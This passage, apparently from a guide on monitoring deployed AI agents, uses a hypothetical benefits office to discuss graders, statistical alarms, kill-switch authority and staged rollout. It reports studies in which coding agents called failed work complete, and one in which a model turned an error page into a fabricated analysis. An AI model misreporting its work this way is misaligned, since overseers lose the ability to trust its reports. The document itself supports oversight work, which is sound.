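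### Process, output and outcome measures

The wage case would score well on most measures an office is likely to collect, because the process was orderly and the letter was clear, even though the outcome was bad. Process measures describe how the agent worked, such as the number of tool calls or the share of requests that the permission system denied. Output measures describe what it produced, such as the clarity of a letter. Outcome measures describe what happened to people as a result, such as wrong payments and upheld appeals.

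Fluent writing can hide a fault. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system in which an error page ended up in stored data. The model turned the page into an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" and sent it to the user as a routine digest, while every automated test passed. Grading the text for fluency would also have missed the error.

Agents' own reports are no substitute for measuring outcomes either. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) labelled a sample of 2,157 final reports from coding agents on long projects. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) compared simple rules based on the result with checks that agents had written for their own programs. The simple rules missed 7–9% of failures in two video games and a task that adjusts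 computing capacity. Under standard instructions, the agents' checks missed half or more in four domains. In a further environment, AppWorld, the program couldn't observe whether its report was correct, so no outcome rule was possible, and a general monitor missed 61% of failures.

As in AppWorld, and unlike in a video game, nothing on the screen changes when a benefits office demands the wrong sum. Suppose the office sends 500 repayment demands a month and 5% of them are wrong. If one in five of the people affected appeals and a tribunal takes four months, the office learns in July about five of the 25 wrong demands it made in March. It never hears from the other 20 people, who may have paid, given up or failed to notice. By July it has also sent another 2,000 demands, about 100 of them wrong.

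The office can get an earlier estimate by checking a random sample of cases each month. An officer could work out each award from payslips and the original rules, without seeing the agent's figure. This takes weeks instead of months and includes people who would never appeal. It is also harder to manipulate than the number of successful appeals, which a manager could reduce by making the appeal form harder to find. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this general problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure tends to lose its value once people are under pressure to improve it.

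Outcomes still can't replace the other measures because, as Kirgis and colleagues argue, a correct result can hide a harmful step. If the benefits agent read a claimant's psychiatric notes before arriving at the right award, only the tool calls would reveal it. Process measures are also available soonest. If permission denials jump in the morning, someone can investigate that afternoon, though the cause may turn out to be a harmless change in the payment system.

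### Judging traces with rules

Judging the traces by hand would take officers 2,500 hours a month, at 15 minutes for each of 10,000 cases. The cheapest alternative is to check them with rules written in ordinary software. The main expense of a rule such as "no letter before the address change" is writing and maintaining it, since running it on every case costs almost nothing.

Rules miss what the engineers didn't foresee. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared rules with expert judgements on 1,302 runs of web agents. When the rules counted a run as successful, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, but the rules recognised only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. An agent that reached the goal by an unexpected route could fail the rule. The agents tested are now old, but listing every acceptable route in advance is just as difficult for newer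 ones.

Rules can also pass runs that failed. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents that extract figures from technical datasheets. Its detector checked whether an agent had used the required tools, and it found all 50 silent failures that the researchers had planted in one model's runs. But they had planted those failures by withholding exactly those tools. An agent that used all the required tools on the wrong datasheet would pass, just as the benefits agent passed after querying the right register and misreading the answer.

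The benefits office should test a rule by causing a fault on purpose and checking whether the alarm goes off. Wu found 67 checks that had been running on empty text for months, so they could not have detected anything. An engineer could insert a test case in which the letter goes out before the address change, and repeat the test after every software update.

### Judging traces with an AI grader

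An AI grader is a language model that reads a trace and scores it against written criteria. Vendors usually charge by the token, which is a word fragment. If an agent produces 10,000 traces a month and each averages 20,000 tokens, the grader would read 200 million tokens. At an assumed price of £1 per million, that would cost £200 a month, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle to grading every trace.

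Some of the evidence on graders' accuracy is encouraging. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 931 runs of agents that operate smartphones. Two to four people labelled each run as a success or failure and settled disagreements by discussion. The best grader matched the final label 90.9% of the time, while pairs of people agreed 88.4% of the time before discussion. The weakest combination of method and model matched it only 76.4% of the time. *ClawTrack* (2026) found that a grader agreed with experts on the quality of an agent's process almost as well as the experts agreed with each other, though it compared them on only 50 turns.

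Raw agreement can flatter a grader when most cases have the same answer. If 2% of benefits cases are faulty, a grader that passes everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 98% of the time and finds no faults. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa measures agreement between two graders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a rule-based check with an AI grader on whether each of 1,917 traces supported the agent's answer, and the two agreed on 77.6% of them. The rule accepted 20.9% of answers and the grader 6.4%, so by chance both would accept about 1% (0.209 × 0.064) and both would reject about 74% (0.791 × 0.936). They would therefore agree about 75% of the time by chance, so kappa is only 0.09.

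In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built tests from 252,557 real agent sessions. On 84 responses, a panel of three AI graders agreed with people 81.0% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. But the average pass rate across the study was 26.7%, so a grader that failed everything would probably also have agreed with people fairly often. The panel also tended to give higher scores than people did.

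Graders do best on things that anyone could look up. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another test of phone agents, the grader made no errors when judging taps and swipes, but was wrong 13–16% of the time on questions such as whether a summary was correct. Such a grader would probably also pass the wage case unless someone had given it the register's list of codes. Wang and colleagues found that graders built on different models can err in opposite directions, one too strict and the other too lenient. If the office switches its grader to a new model, the agent's measured failure rate may change even if the agent stays the same.

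*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to calibrate a grader. The office would draw cases from every type of verdict, including passes, and have people label them without seeing the grader's verdict. It would repeat this whenever the grader's model changes. Dubois and colleagues also advise asking the grader to cite the part of the trace that supports its verdict, because graders sometimes report things that aren't in the trace.

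The labelled cases let the office correct the grader's totals. Let *s* be the share of faulty cases that the grader flags, *f* the share of good cases that it flags by mistake, and *q* the share of all cases that it flags. Then the true share of faulty cases is

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If the grader flags 90% of faulty cases (*s*) and 10% of sound ones (*f*), and it flags 11.6% of cases overall, the estimated fault rate is 1.6/80, or 2%. But if *f* is really 11%, the true rate is only about 0.8%. A one-point error in *f* would make the estimate more than double the true rate, so the grader is better for finding cases worth reading than for measuring how often a rare fault occurs.

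### Judging traces with a random human sample

To measure the fault rate, the office needs people to review a random sample of cases. Reviewing 200 cases a month at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours, about a third of one officer's time. If the reviewers find four faulty cases, the best estimate of the fault rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 5%. That range is wide, but it doesn't depend on the grader's error rates or on anyone having predicted the type of fault.

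Wu's experience suggests that this last advantage is considerable. Over eight weeks, his personal system had 22 incidents in which something failed while the automated indicators showed no problem. The system had 4,286 automated tests, yet roughly 70% of the incidents were caught by a person looking at its output. The failures had gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The evidence for the percentage is weak because it comes from one person's system, Wu classified the incidents himself with the help of an AI model, and the count excludes failures that nobody noticed. But the incidents are good evidence that a large test suite can miss problems that a person reading the output notices.

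Human review also misses errors. A sample of 200 will probably miss a fault that affects one case in 1,000, and reviewers who see the agent's calculation first may repeat its mistakes. Reviewers also contradict one another, and *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found labels in an existing collection of annotated traces that conflicted with the text they referred to. The office can calibrate its reviewers by having two of them check some cases independently and by including cases with known errors.

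The three methods work best together. Min and colleagues used rules to search for candidates and an inexpensive model to read only those. For an average request, the rules scanned about 128,000 sessions and passed 706 to the model. With the same budget of 10 million tokens, this found 57 confirmed sessions on average, compared with 17 when the model read sessions without a rule-based search first. However, the approach only works for behaviour that leaves a searchable sign. Once the benefits office knew about the problem, it could search for every case with period code 2, but it would probably depend on a claimant or a human reviewer to discover the problem in the first place.

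### What Australian agencies have to monitor

The Australian Government has turned some of this into formal criteria in an addendum on agents to its AI technical standard. Criterion AGT.8.1 requires agencies to continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment. It lists 13 things this monitoring may include, such as whether the agent stays within its permitted scope, the order of its actions, error messages from failed tool calls, misuse of tools, and stale or poisoned memory. Monitoring is mandatory, but the word "may" leaves the choice of measures largely to the agency.

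Criterion AGT.8.2 is a recommendation, marked by "should", to set up a "control tower", a central layer where business, system and governance teams can see which agents are running, what they cost, and whether they are secure and compliant. A control tower may include real-time dashboards, error tracing, audit trails and version records. If the address register changes its format, the agency could use the control tower to find which agents use the register, so that each team doesn't have to discover the problem separately. The control tower may also be used to ensure that each agent uses the best available model for its performance and cost, but switching models too often will keep invalidating the agency's test results.

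Both lists consist mostly of process and operational measures, and neither includes wrong payments, complaints or appeals. The companion criteria on evaluation come somewhat closer to measuring outcomes. The Australian Government suggests comparing results with a set of known correct answers (AGT.6.1) and checking, among other things, that the agent passes accurate parameters to its tools (AGT.6.2). The wage case would satisfy AGT.6.2, since the agent queried the right register for the right person and period. An agency has to add its own outcome measure to catch a case like this.

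### The privacy objection

A full set of traces is a second copy of the office's most sensitive records. It contains incomes, addresses, health notes and family quarrels that claimants described in their letters, and a control tower could make it available to people who never handled those cases. Claimants who depend on the benefit can't realistically refuse to have their data recorded. A critic could reasonably argue that the office is exposing everyone's data to catch errors that affect a few.

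One way to reduce privacy risk is redaction, which means removing or replacing personal details before storage or analysis. Min and colleagues removed identifying information from all sessions before using them for research, and Qi and colleagues recommend keeping personal data in logs to a minimum. But redaction can remove too little or too much. Rao and colleagues cite research in which detection software mostly missed sensitive material in conversations, and other work showing that times and details of activity can identify a person even without a name. Removing too much defeats the purpose of keeping records. If every address were blacked out, for example, nobody could discover that letters were going to landlords.

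The office can avoid part of this problem by storing the result of a check instead of the data. Entries such as "letter address matches current register: no" can be counted each month without revealing where anyone lives. Analysts could work with these entries and case keys, while the full traces stay in a separate store. A reviewer would open a full trace only for a sampled case, a complaint or an investigation, and the system would record who opened it and why. The officers also need some protection, because the traces record how long each of them spends on every approval.

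Retention periods limit how much can leak at once, but they have to be long enough for outcomes to arrive. If the office deletes full traces after 90 days and a tribunal takes four months, the entry with period code 2 will be gone before the claimant's appeal is heard. She would lose the best evidence that the agent made the mistake. A more sensible rule is to keep the full trace until the appeal deadline has passed and any appeal is over, then keep only the versions, check results and final outcome.

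## From a warning sign to an intervention

A flag from an AI grader or a rise in returned letters is a sign that something may be wrong, and the benefits office has to decide whether to act and how drastically. The decision depends on how likely the sign is to be false, how many claimants a real fault would already have reached, and how bad it would be to intervene unnecessarily.

### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

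Suppose 10 of the 10,000 monthly cases are seriously wrong, for example because the agent demands money from people who owe nothing. A monitor that catches 90% of these cases and raises a false alarm on 2% of the sound ones would flag 9 wrong cases and about 200 sound ones. Only 9 of the roughly 209 alarms, or 4.3%, would be real.

In general, let *p* be the share of cases that are wrong, *s* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of sound cases that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is then

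*s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

When *p* is very small, *f* matters much more than *s*. A monitor that caught all 10 wrong cases would raise the share of real alarms to only 4.8%. To make half the alarms real, the office would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.09%.

The alarms are still worth reading. Reviewing a month's 209 alarms takes about 52 hours, at 15 minutes each, and finds nine serious errors, while reviewing 209 random cases a month would find one about every five months. But the office can't treat an alarm as proof of an error. If it paused the agent at every alarm, there would be about ten pauses per working day, nearly all of them unnecessary.

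A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Such a second monitor, with the same accuracy, would cut the 209 alarms to about 12, of which 8 would be real. But two graders that both misread the wage register's period codes will clear the same wrong demand.

The number of false alarms also depends on what the monitor checks. If it checks each of the 20 tool calls in a case separately, with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm each time, it will flag about a third of all sound cases. That is about 3,300 cases a month, even though the error rate per check is still 2%.

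### How long a fault runs before someone sees it

Suppose the office has no such monitor, and reviewers read a random 2% of cases, or 200 a month. If one case in 1,000 is seriously wrong, they will come across one for every 1/(0.02 × 0.001) = 50,000 cases the office handles, on average. The average detection delay is then five months, by which time about 50 claimants have received a seriously wrong decision. There is a 9% chance that the reviewers find no serious errors in a year. If they recognise only half of the serious errors they read, the average delay doubles to ten months.

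The office can shorten the delay by reading more of the cases that are most likely to go wrong. Suppose 1,000 of the monthly cases involve a large repayment or a recent change of job, and these contain 6 of the 10 serious errors. If the reviewers use 150 of their 200 monthly reviews on this group and 50 on the other 9,000 cases, they find on average 0.9 serious errors a month in the first group, and the average delay falls from five months to about one.

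Errors in the low-risk group, however, take longer to find. The remaining four errors a month are spread over 9,000 cases, of which the reviewers read only one in 180. Finding the first error takes 45 months on average, compared with 12.5 months under random sampling. Risk-weighted sampling therefore works best for faults the office already expects, and an unexpected fault in routine address changes could run for years. The office should keep some random reviews and set a minimum number of reviews for the low-risk group.

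It also has to correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall fault rate. Each error found in the low-risk group stands for 180 cases, and each one in the high-risk group for fewer than seven. A simple average of the 200 reviews would make the agent look much worse than it is.

### Why repeated significance tests mislead

Some faults show up as a gradual rise in a common event. Suppose officers normally reject 5% of the agent's 500 monthly repayment proposals, and the office wants to know quickly if that share doubles. The office could run a significance test every week on all the data so far and raise an alarm when the *p*-value falls below 0.05. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed.

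The 5% error rate applies to a single test at a time fixed in advance. Each further look adds another chance of a false alarm, because the rejection rate fluctuates even when the agent stays the same. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, point out that someone who keeps testing until the result is significant is certain to get a false alarm eventually. They show a commercial dashboard on which a comparison of two identical web pages crossed the 95% threshold. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), testing 100 times as the sample grew produced a false positive 37.6% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a single test at the end. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports about 35% in a different set-up.

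*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) recommends tests that remain valid however often people look at the results, and argues that nobody can enforce a ban on looking. Such a ban also wouldn't help an office whose purpose is to find faults early.

These tests work like a bet. A gambler starts with £1 and bets that the rejection rate has doubled, at odds that are fair if it is still 5%. Each rejection doubles her money (0.10/0.05), and each approval leaves her with 94.7% of it (0.90/0.95). If the rate hasn't changed, the chance that her money ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20, by Ville's inequality. The office can therefore check her winnings every hour and raise the alarm at £20, while keeping its overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5%.

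This freedom makes the test less sensitive. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, these tests had false-positive rates of about 2%, but with 200 pupils per group they detected a real difference only 17–21% of the time, compared with 52% for an ordinary test planned for that sample size.

### The cumulative-sum rule

The gambler has another problem if the agent works well at first. After 1,000 normal proposals she has practically no money left, and even at the doubled rejection rate she would typically need about 800 more just to get back to £1. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by never letting her fall below her starting stake. It works with logarithms, so multiplying her money becomes adding to a sum, and £1 becomes zero:

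*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₜ)

*W*ₜ = ln(*c*_A / *c*₀) if officers reject proposal *t*

*W*ₜ = ln((1 − *c*_A) / (1 − *c*₀)) if they approve it

Here *c*₀ is the normal rejection rate and *c*_A is the rate the office wants to detect. If these are 5% and 10%, each rejection adds 0.693 and each approval subtracts 0.054. The office raises the alarm when the sum passes a limit, say 5.

In the following run, an update makes the agent miscalculate many repayments shortly after the second rejection.

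| Rejection | Approvals since the previous one | Sum before | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 14 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.53 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.12 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.54 | 2.23 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.18 | 2.87 |
| 7 | 4 | 2.65 | 3.35 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.24 | 3.93 |
| 9 | 3 | 3.77 | 4.46 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.41 | 5.10 (alarm) |

The first two rejections are far enough apart that the sum falls back to zero between them. The next eight come within 29 proposals, little more than a day's work, and trigger the alarm. A monthly report might not have shown the problem until weeks later.

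A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. By a standard approximation, a limit of 5 gives one false alarm about every 21 months and detects a doubled rejection rate after about 200 proposals, or 12 days. A limit of 3 shortens the delay to a week but gives a false alarm about every two and a half months.

*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) describes a way to set the limit by simulation. The office would generate thousands of sequences in which the rejection rate stays normal, record the highest value the sum reaches in each, and choose a limit that only, say, 1% of the sequences exceed. It must first fix their length, because the chance of a false alarm approaches 100% if the rule runs long enough.

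Hubig and colleagues wanted to replace a German system in which regulators compared hospitals' annual averages and sometimes intervened a year and a half after the event. But the rule they simulated often missed real deteriorations, especially in hospitals with about seven relevant patients a year. The benefits office would have the same difficulty with claimants who need large print, because they account for only about ten of the 500 monthly proposals.

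The rule also depends on the size of the change it is tuned to detect. If the rejection rate rises from 5% to only 6%, the sum still tends to fall, because the approvals outweigh the extra rejections. The sum then passes the limit only when rejections happen to cluster, which takes roughly five months instead of 12 days. According to *Many Steps into One* (2026), a study of when agents should stop reusing stored reasoning, analyses of wrongly tuned rules usually assume that the sum rises after a change, so they leave this situation out. The office can run a second rule tuned to smaller changes, but this causes more false alarms.

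### Sequential tests for language models and agents

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) proposes monitoring a deployed model by looking for the moment when its behaviour changed. The operator scores each interaction, for example by whether a person had to correct the answer, and raises an alarm as soon as a statistic computed from all scores so far exceeds a limit. Xie reports no experiments, but points out that error rates measured before the change may no longer hold, so the operator may have to measure them again after an alarm.

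*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) looks for trouble within a single run, using a second model that scores the agent's progress after every step. A simple rule would stop the run whenever the score dropped too low, but this repeats the mistake of using a test many times when it was designed to be used once. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the researchers allowed false alarms on up to 40% of successful runs. The simple rule raised false alarms on 60% of them, and the researchers' sequential test did so on 31%. The sequential test caught 78% of the failing runs, compared with 84% for the simple rule.

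Those false-alarm rates are far too high for a benefits office. The method allows lower rates, but they require more successful runs that people have labelled. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 2%, the office needs at least 149 such runs, and for 0.1% it needs 2,995. This is the rule of three again, applied to the monitor instead of the agent. The six datasets consisted of maths problems and questions with known answers, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would detect privacy breaches or wrong payments.

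*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) used a cumulative sum to detect when an agent's steps became unusual compared with its healthy runs. When calibrated on one model and used on another, the monitor did no better than chance and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the new model, it worked reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.885. If a benefits office's supplier replaced the model, the office would have to recalibrate the monitor just when it most needed a reliable one.

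Simple software checks did better than the statistical monitor in the same study. They recalculated each total from the data the agent had received, and caught 60% of failures without a false alarm in 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17%. With only 63 healthy runs, the checks' true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%, by the rule of three. Dubey deliberately caused most of the failures in the wider study, so real ones may be harder to catch. The checks would probably miss the error in the demand based on fortnightly wages, because the £300 figure did come from the register.

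### Predicting a violation before it happens

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tries to raise the alarm before harm occurs in runs where each step seems acceptable by itself. For example, an agent might read customers' emails, save them to a file, and then send a summary containing personal details through an external email service.

Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules assign each of the 60 possible combinations to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The researchers ran an agent built on Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated office tasks, about nine times per task. They used 285 of these runs to estimate how likely an agent at one level is to be at each other level after the next step. These estimates form a Markov chain,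 a model in which the next state depends only on the present one.

Applying the one-step probabilities repeatedly gives the risk over several steps. An agent at the mild level, for instance, had a 13% chance of a violation on its next step and a 46% chance within five steps. The monitor uses separate estimates for four types of task and intervenes when the risk for the current type passes a threshold.

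On the 72 remaining runs, the monitor flagged 94.7% of those that ended in a violation and 11.8% of the safe ones. Its warnings came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. An AI grader that judged each step separately flagged 52.6% of the runs that ended in a violation and 38.2% of the safe ones. Showing the grader the three latest actions raised these rates to 57.9% and 47.1%.

These results look less impressive given how much the violation rate varied by type of task. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 runs in system administration and debugging. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run before the agent took a step would have caught 97% of all violations, with false alarms on 12% of safe runs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that tracking the agent's steps detects more violations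 than knowing the type of task.

The test tasks also differ from ordinary use. The researchers designed them with opportunities for violations, and 38 of the 72 test runs contained a violation. At the benefits office's rate of 10 in 10,000, the same accuracy would produce about 1,180 false alarms a month and nine real ones, so fewer than 1% of alarms would be real. The simulated environment had no real recipients, and the rules were based on which tools the agent used, not on what it wrote. Reading sensitive data and then irreversibly sending something over a network counted as a violation even if the message was harmless. By that definition, a benefits agent would commit a violation in almost every case, because it reads the claimant's wages and then emails her a decision, even when the decision is correct.

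Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge the limits of the simulation and the labels. They also caution against taking literally their result that every agent eventually commits a violation. That result follows from a model in which risk never falls and no task ever ends. Watching sequences is still a useful idea, but the benefits office would need rules about content, such as one that checks whether a letter contains another claimant's data.

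### Graded responses and who may order them

An alarm that is real 4.3% of the time can justify a cheap response but not an expensive one. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *H* the harm that a response would prevent and *C* its cost, the response is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose the monitor flags a £600 repayment demand. Holding it for review prevents an expected £26 of harm (0.043 × £600) and costs perhaps £8 of an officer's time, so the office should hold it. Pausing the whole agent for a day would delay about 480 cases at £10 each, which costs £4,800, as much as eight wrong demands. The agent proposes 24 demands a day, so a third would have to be wrong for the pause to cover its cost. Removing only the agent's permission to propose repayments would prevent the same harm without delaying other cases. These sums leave out distress and lost trust, which can justify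 acting earlier, but they show why the office needs options between doing nothing and switching the agent off.

Official guidance supports such a range. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people by default, and that unexpected behaviour automatically reduce an agent's permissions. The Australian Government's addendum requires agencies to set minimum technical requirements for kill switches and connect them to operational controls. Neither document specifies which official should activate a kill switch. The benefits office could divide that authority as follows.

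| Response | When it fits | Who may order it | Who may lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a human | One doubtful case | Software, under rules the office sets | The reviewing officer |
| Block an action | A letter or payment breaks a fixed rule | Software or any officer | A second officer |
| Remove a permission | Several errors involve the same tool | Software or the duty manager | The service owner |
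| Pause the agent | A fault is spreading and its cause is unclear | Any officer on duty | The service owner |
| Roll back | The fault began with a known change | The technical lead | The service owner, after new tests |
| Shut down | The agent is unsafe or unlawful and no quick repair exists | The head of the office or a court | The head of the office, after an outside review |

Stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it. An officer who sees 50 wrong letters in the print queue should be able to stop the agent without first finding the service owner or fearing for her job if the alarm is false. The agent should have no control over either decision. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to prevent agents from changing their own privileges, and to let designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval.

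Attackers can also exploit automatic responses. Someone who learned that the service pauses after 20 suspicious attachments in an hour could send that many deliberately, and claimants would wait longer for their money. It is therefore safer to let software impose narrow restrictions by itself and alert a person who can order wider ones.

A rerun can sometimes repair a fault before it has any effect. Dubey restarted flagged runs from their last fact-gathering step, which recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for simply trying again. The office could do the same while a repayment proposal is still a draft.

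### Rehearsing a stop

The Australian Signals Directorate also tells organisations to test their incident procedures. The benefits office handles about 60 cases per working hour, so if a stop order takes 30 minutes to reach someone with the right password, the faulty agent handles about 30 more claimants in the meantime. A rehearsal measures the actual delay, which could be five minutes or two hours.

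For a realistic rehearsal, an engineer could plant a fault in a test copy of the agent without warning the duty team. An observer would record when the alarm sounded, when an officer understood it, when she ordered the stop and when the last tool call went through. The team should practise at least once on a Friday evening or while the service owner is on leave.

The rehearsal should also cover what happens after the agent is stopped. If the agent has changed a claimant's address but not yet written to her, someone has to finish the case or reverse the change. Letters may already be at the printing firm, where a switch inside the agent can't stop them. Someone also has to do the agent's work during the stop. If the office has cut the officers who used to handle these cases, its managers will hesitate to use the switch, so the office should practise running the most urgent payments by hand.

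### Alarm fatigue and over-trust

An officer who works through the monitor's 209 alarms finds about 22 false ones for every real one. People tend to take alarms less seriously after many false ones, which is known as alarm fatigue. Hospitals have long had this problem with prescribing software, and doctors override most of its drug warnings. Hubig and colleagues want to keep false alarms rare so that clinicians trust the method. The evidence for AI agents is more limited. GovTech's employees grew tired of constant approval requests, and many software practitioners admit to letting agents run with little monitoring, but neither finding shows how many errors people miss as a result.

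The effect could be large because the catch rates multiply. If the monitor flags 90% of serious errors and tired reviewers recognise half of those, the office catches 45%. A better monitor can raise that to 50% at most, while restoring the reviewers' attention could double it.

Over-trust has a different cause. When an agent is right 95% of the time, its reviewers learn that checking is usually a waste of effort. Qi and colleagues warn that explanations can make over-trust worse if they don't reflect how the agent reached its result. In the wage case, the line "She earns £300 a week" could have had this effect on the officer.

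The office can measure over-trust with planted errors. Suppose it adds 20 wrong proposals to the month's 500 and blocks the planted ones from taking effect. If officers reject eight of the 20, their estimated catch rate is 40%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. If 25 of the genuine proposals are also wrong, officers probably stop about ten of them and approve the other 15. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because officers who spot a demand for £90,000 may still miss a mistake about fortnightly pay.

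Several changes to the work can reduce both problems:

- The office sets the monitor's threshold by the hours available. A team with 50 hours a month can read 200 alarms properly, and a monitor that raises 1,000 will teach it to skim.
- Software groups alarms with a common cause. If the wage register changes its codes, the team gets one task that lists 150 cases.
- For large sums, officers work out the repayment before they see the agent's figure, as reviewers of the random sample do.
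- Managers don't reward speed of approval, and they tell officers which of their rejections prevented a mistake.

The office can also use the cumulative-sum rule to detect a fall in rejections. If rejections fall but officers still reject the planted errors as often as before, the agent has probably improved.

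## Extending an agent's reach in steps

A staged rollout limits how many people a fault can harm before anyone notices it. If a fault harms 1% of cases and goes unnoticed for a month, it affects 100 claimants when the benefits agent handles the full monthly caseload of 10,000, but only three when it handles 300. It is harder to decide how much can be inferred about the next stage from a clean record at the current one.

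### Five ways exposure can grow

The number of users is the most visible measure of an agent's reach, but an office can also increase exposure without adding users.

| Dimension | Early setting | Later setting | What can newly go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 300 claimants a month | All 10,000 | A fault reaches more people before anyone sees it |
| Task types | Changes of address | Changes in wages | The agent misapplies rules it has not used before |
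| Permissions | Read records | Write to the address database | An error spreads to services that share the database |
| Independence | An officer approves every letter | An officer reads a sample | Nobody stops a wrong letter before it goes out |
| Reversibility | Letters wait a day in the print queue | Letters go out at once | The office can't recall a mistake |

The effects of increasing volume and removing approvals multiply. Suppose the agent gets 2% of its letters wrong, and officers who approve each letter catch 80% of the errors. At 300 letters a month, about one wrong letter goes out. At 3,000 letters a month, 12 wrong letters go out, and if the office also drops the approvals, the number rises to 60. If complaints then jump, nobody can tell which change was the mistake.

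Changing one dimension at a time is therefore safer, but slow. With three settings for each of the five dimensions, going from the lowest to the highest takes ten steps, or most of a year at one step a month. The office can save time by combining steps that affect separate cases, for example by adding claimants who report a move while officers still approve every wage case.

IMDA describes four levels of agent independence. At the lowest, a person approves every action. At the next, the agent and the person work together, and the agent needs approval for significant steps such as writing to a database. At the third, it needs approval only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount. At the highest, a person only observes, perhaps by auditing actions afterwards. One agent can operate at several levels for different tasks. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic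 AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026) describes how the software company Dayos does this with an agent that handles internal IT requests. The agent resets passwords by itself, and people audit these actions every two weeks. For moderately serious problems, it proposes a fix and waits for approval. It can't act at all on requests to change someone's permissions, because mistakes there are serious and hard to reverse.

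An office can also limit the total damage, however often the agent fails. Terminal 3, another company in IMDA's framework, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above the cap. At the benefits office, 24 repayment proposals a day are normal, so the office could have its payment system refuse any beyond 40.

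An agent's exposure can grow without anyone deciding that it should. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, whose permissions the organisation checks only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker who takes over one minor tool then gains all of the procurement agent's access and can approve payments. Approvals that never expire have a similar effect. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious, but a developer who has approved 50 commands over a year has still made the agent much more independent without the agent ever passing a gate. One remedy is to let every permission expire at the next gate unless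 someone renews it.

### The benefits agent in four stages

The benefits office might plan its rollout as follows. Officers decide on repayments throughout.

| Stage | What the agent does | Cases | Gate to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Works on real cases without any effect | 3,000 | Its awards are right as often as an officer's, and no letter in a sample of 300 has the wrong address |
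| Drafts for approval | Proposes letters and address changes to officers | 3,000 | Officers correct fewer than 1% of drafts and catch most planted errors |
| Canary release | Sends letters and changes addresses in a random 3% of cases | 630, over about two months | Reviewers find at most two failures, and complaints are no more common than in officers' cases |
| Wider use | Does the same in 10%, then 30%, then all cases | 1,000 to 10,000 a month | The same checks, separately for each type of task |

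In shadow mode, software intercepts everything the agent tries to write or send. Officers handle the cases as usual without seeing the agent's results, and the office later compares those results with the officers' own. If the agent changes an address and later looks up the record, it finds the old address, because the change was intercepted, and may try again. The agent therefore needs a temporary copy of the record that keeps its changes until the run ends.

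Shadow mode lets the agent work through 3,000 cases without exposing any claimant to a wrong letter or decision from it. The agent still reads personal data and queries outside registers, so privacy risks remain. If officers disagree with each other on 3% of cases, even a good agent will disagree with them about 90 times in 3,000, and someone has to work out who was right. Shadow mode also can't show how claimants respond to the agent's letters, because they never receive any.

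In the next stage, officers approve the agent's drafts, so complaints from claimants understate its error rate. If the agent gets 2% of its drafts wrong and officers catch 80% of those errors, claimants see a failure rate of 0.4%. An office that judges the agent by complaints might conclude that it no longer needs the officers, but removing them would raise the failure rate fivefold. Before extending the agent's reach, the office has to count the officers' corrections as failures of the agent and use planted errors to estimate what the officers miss.

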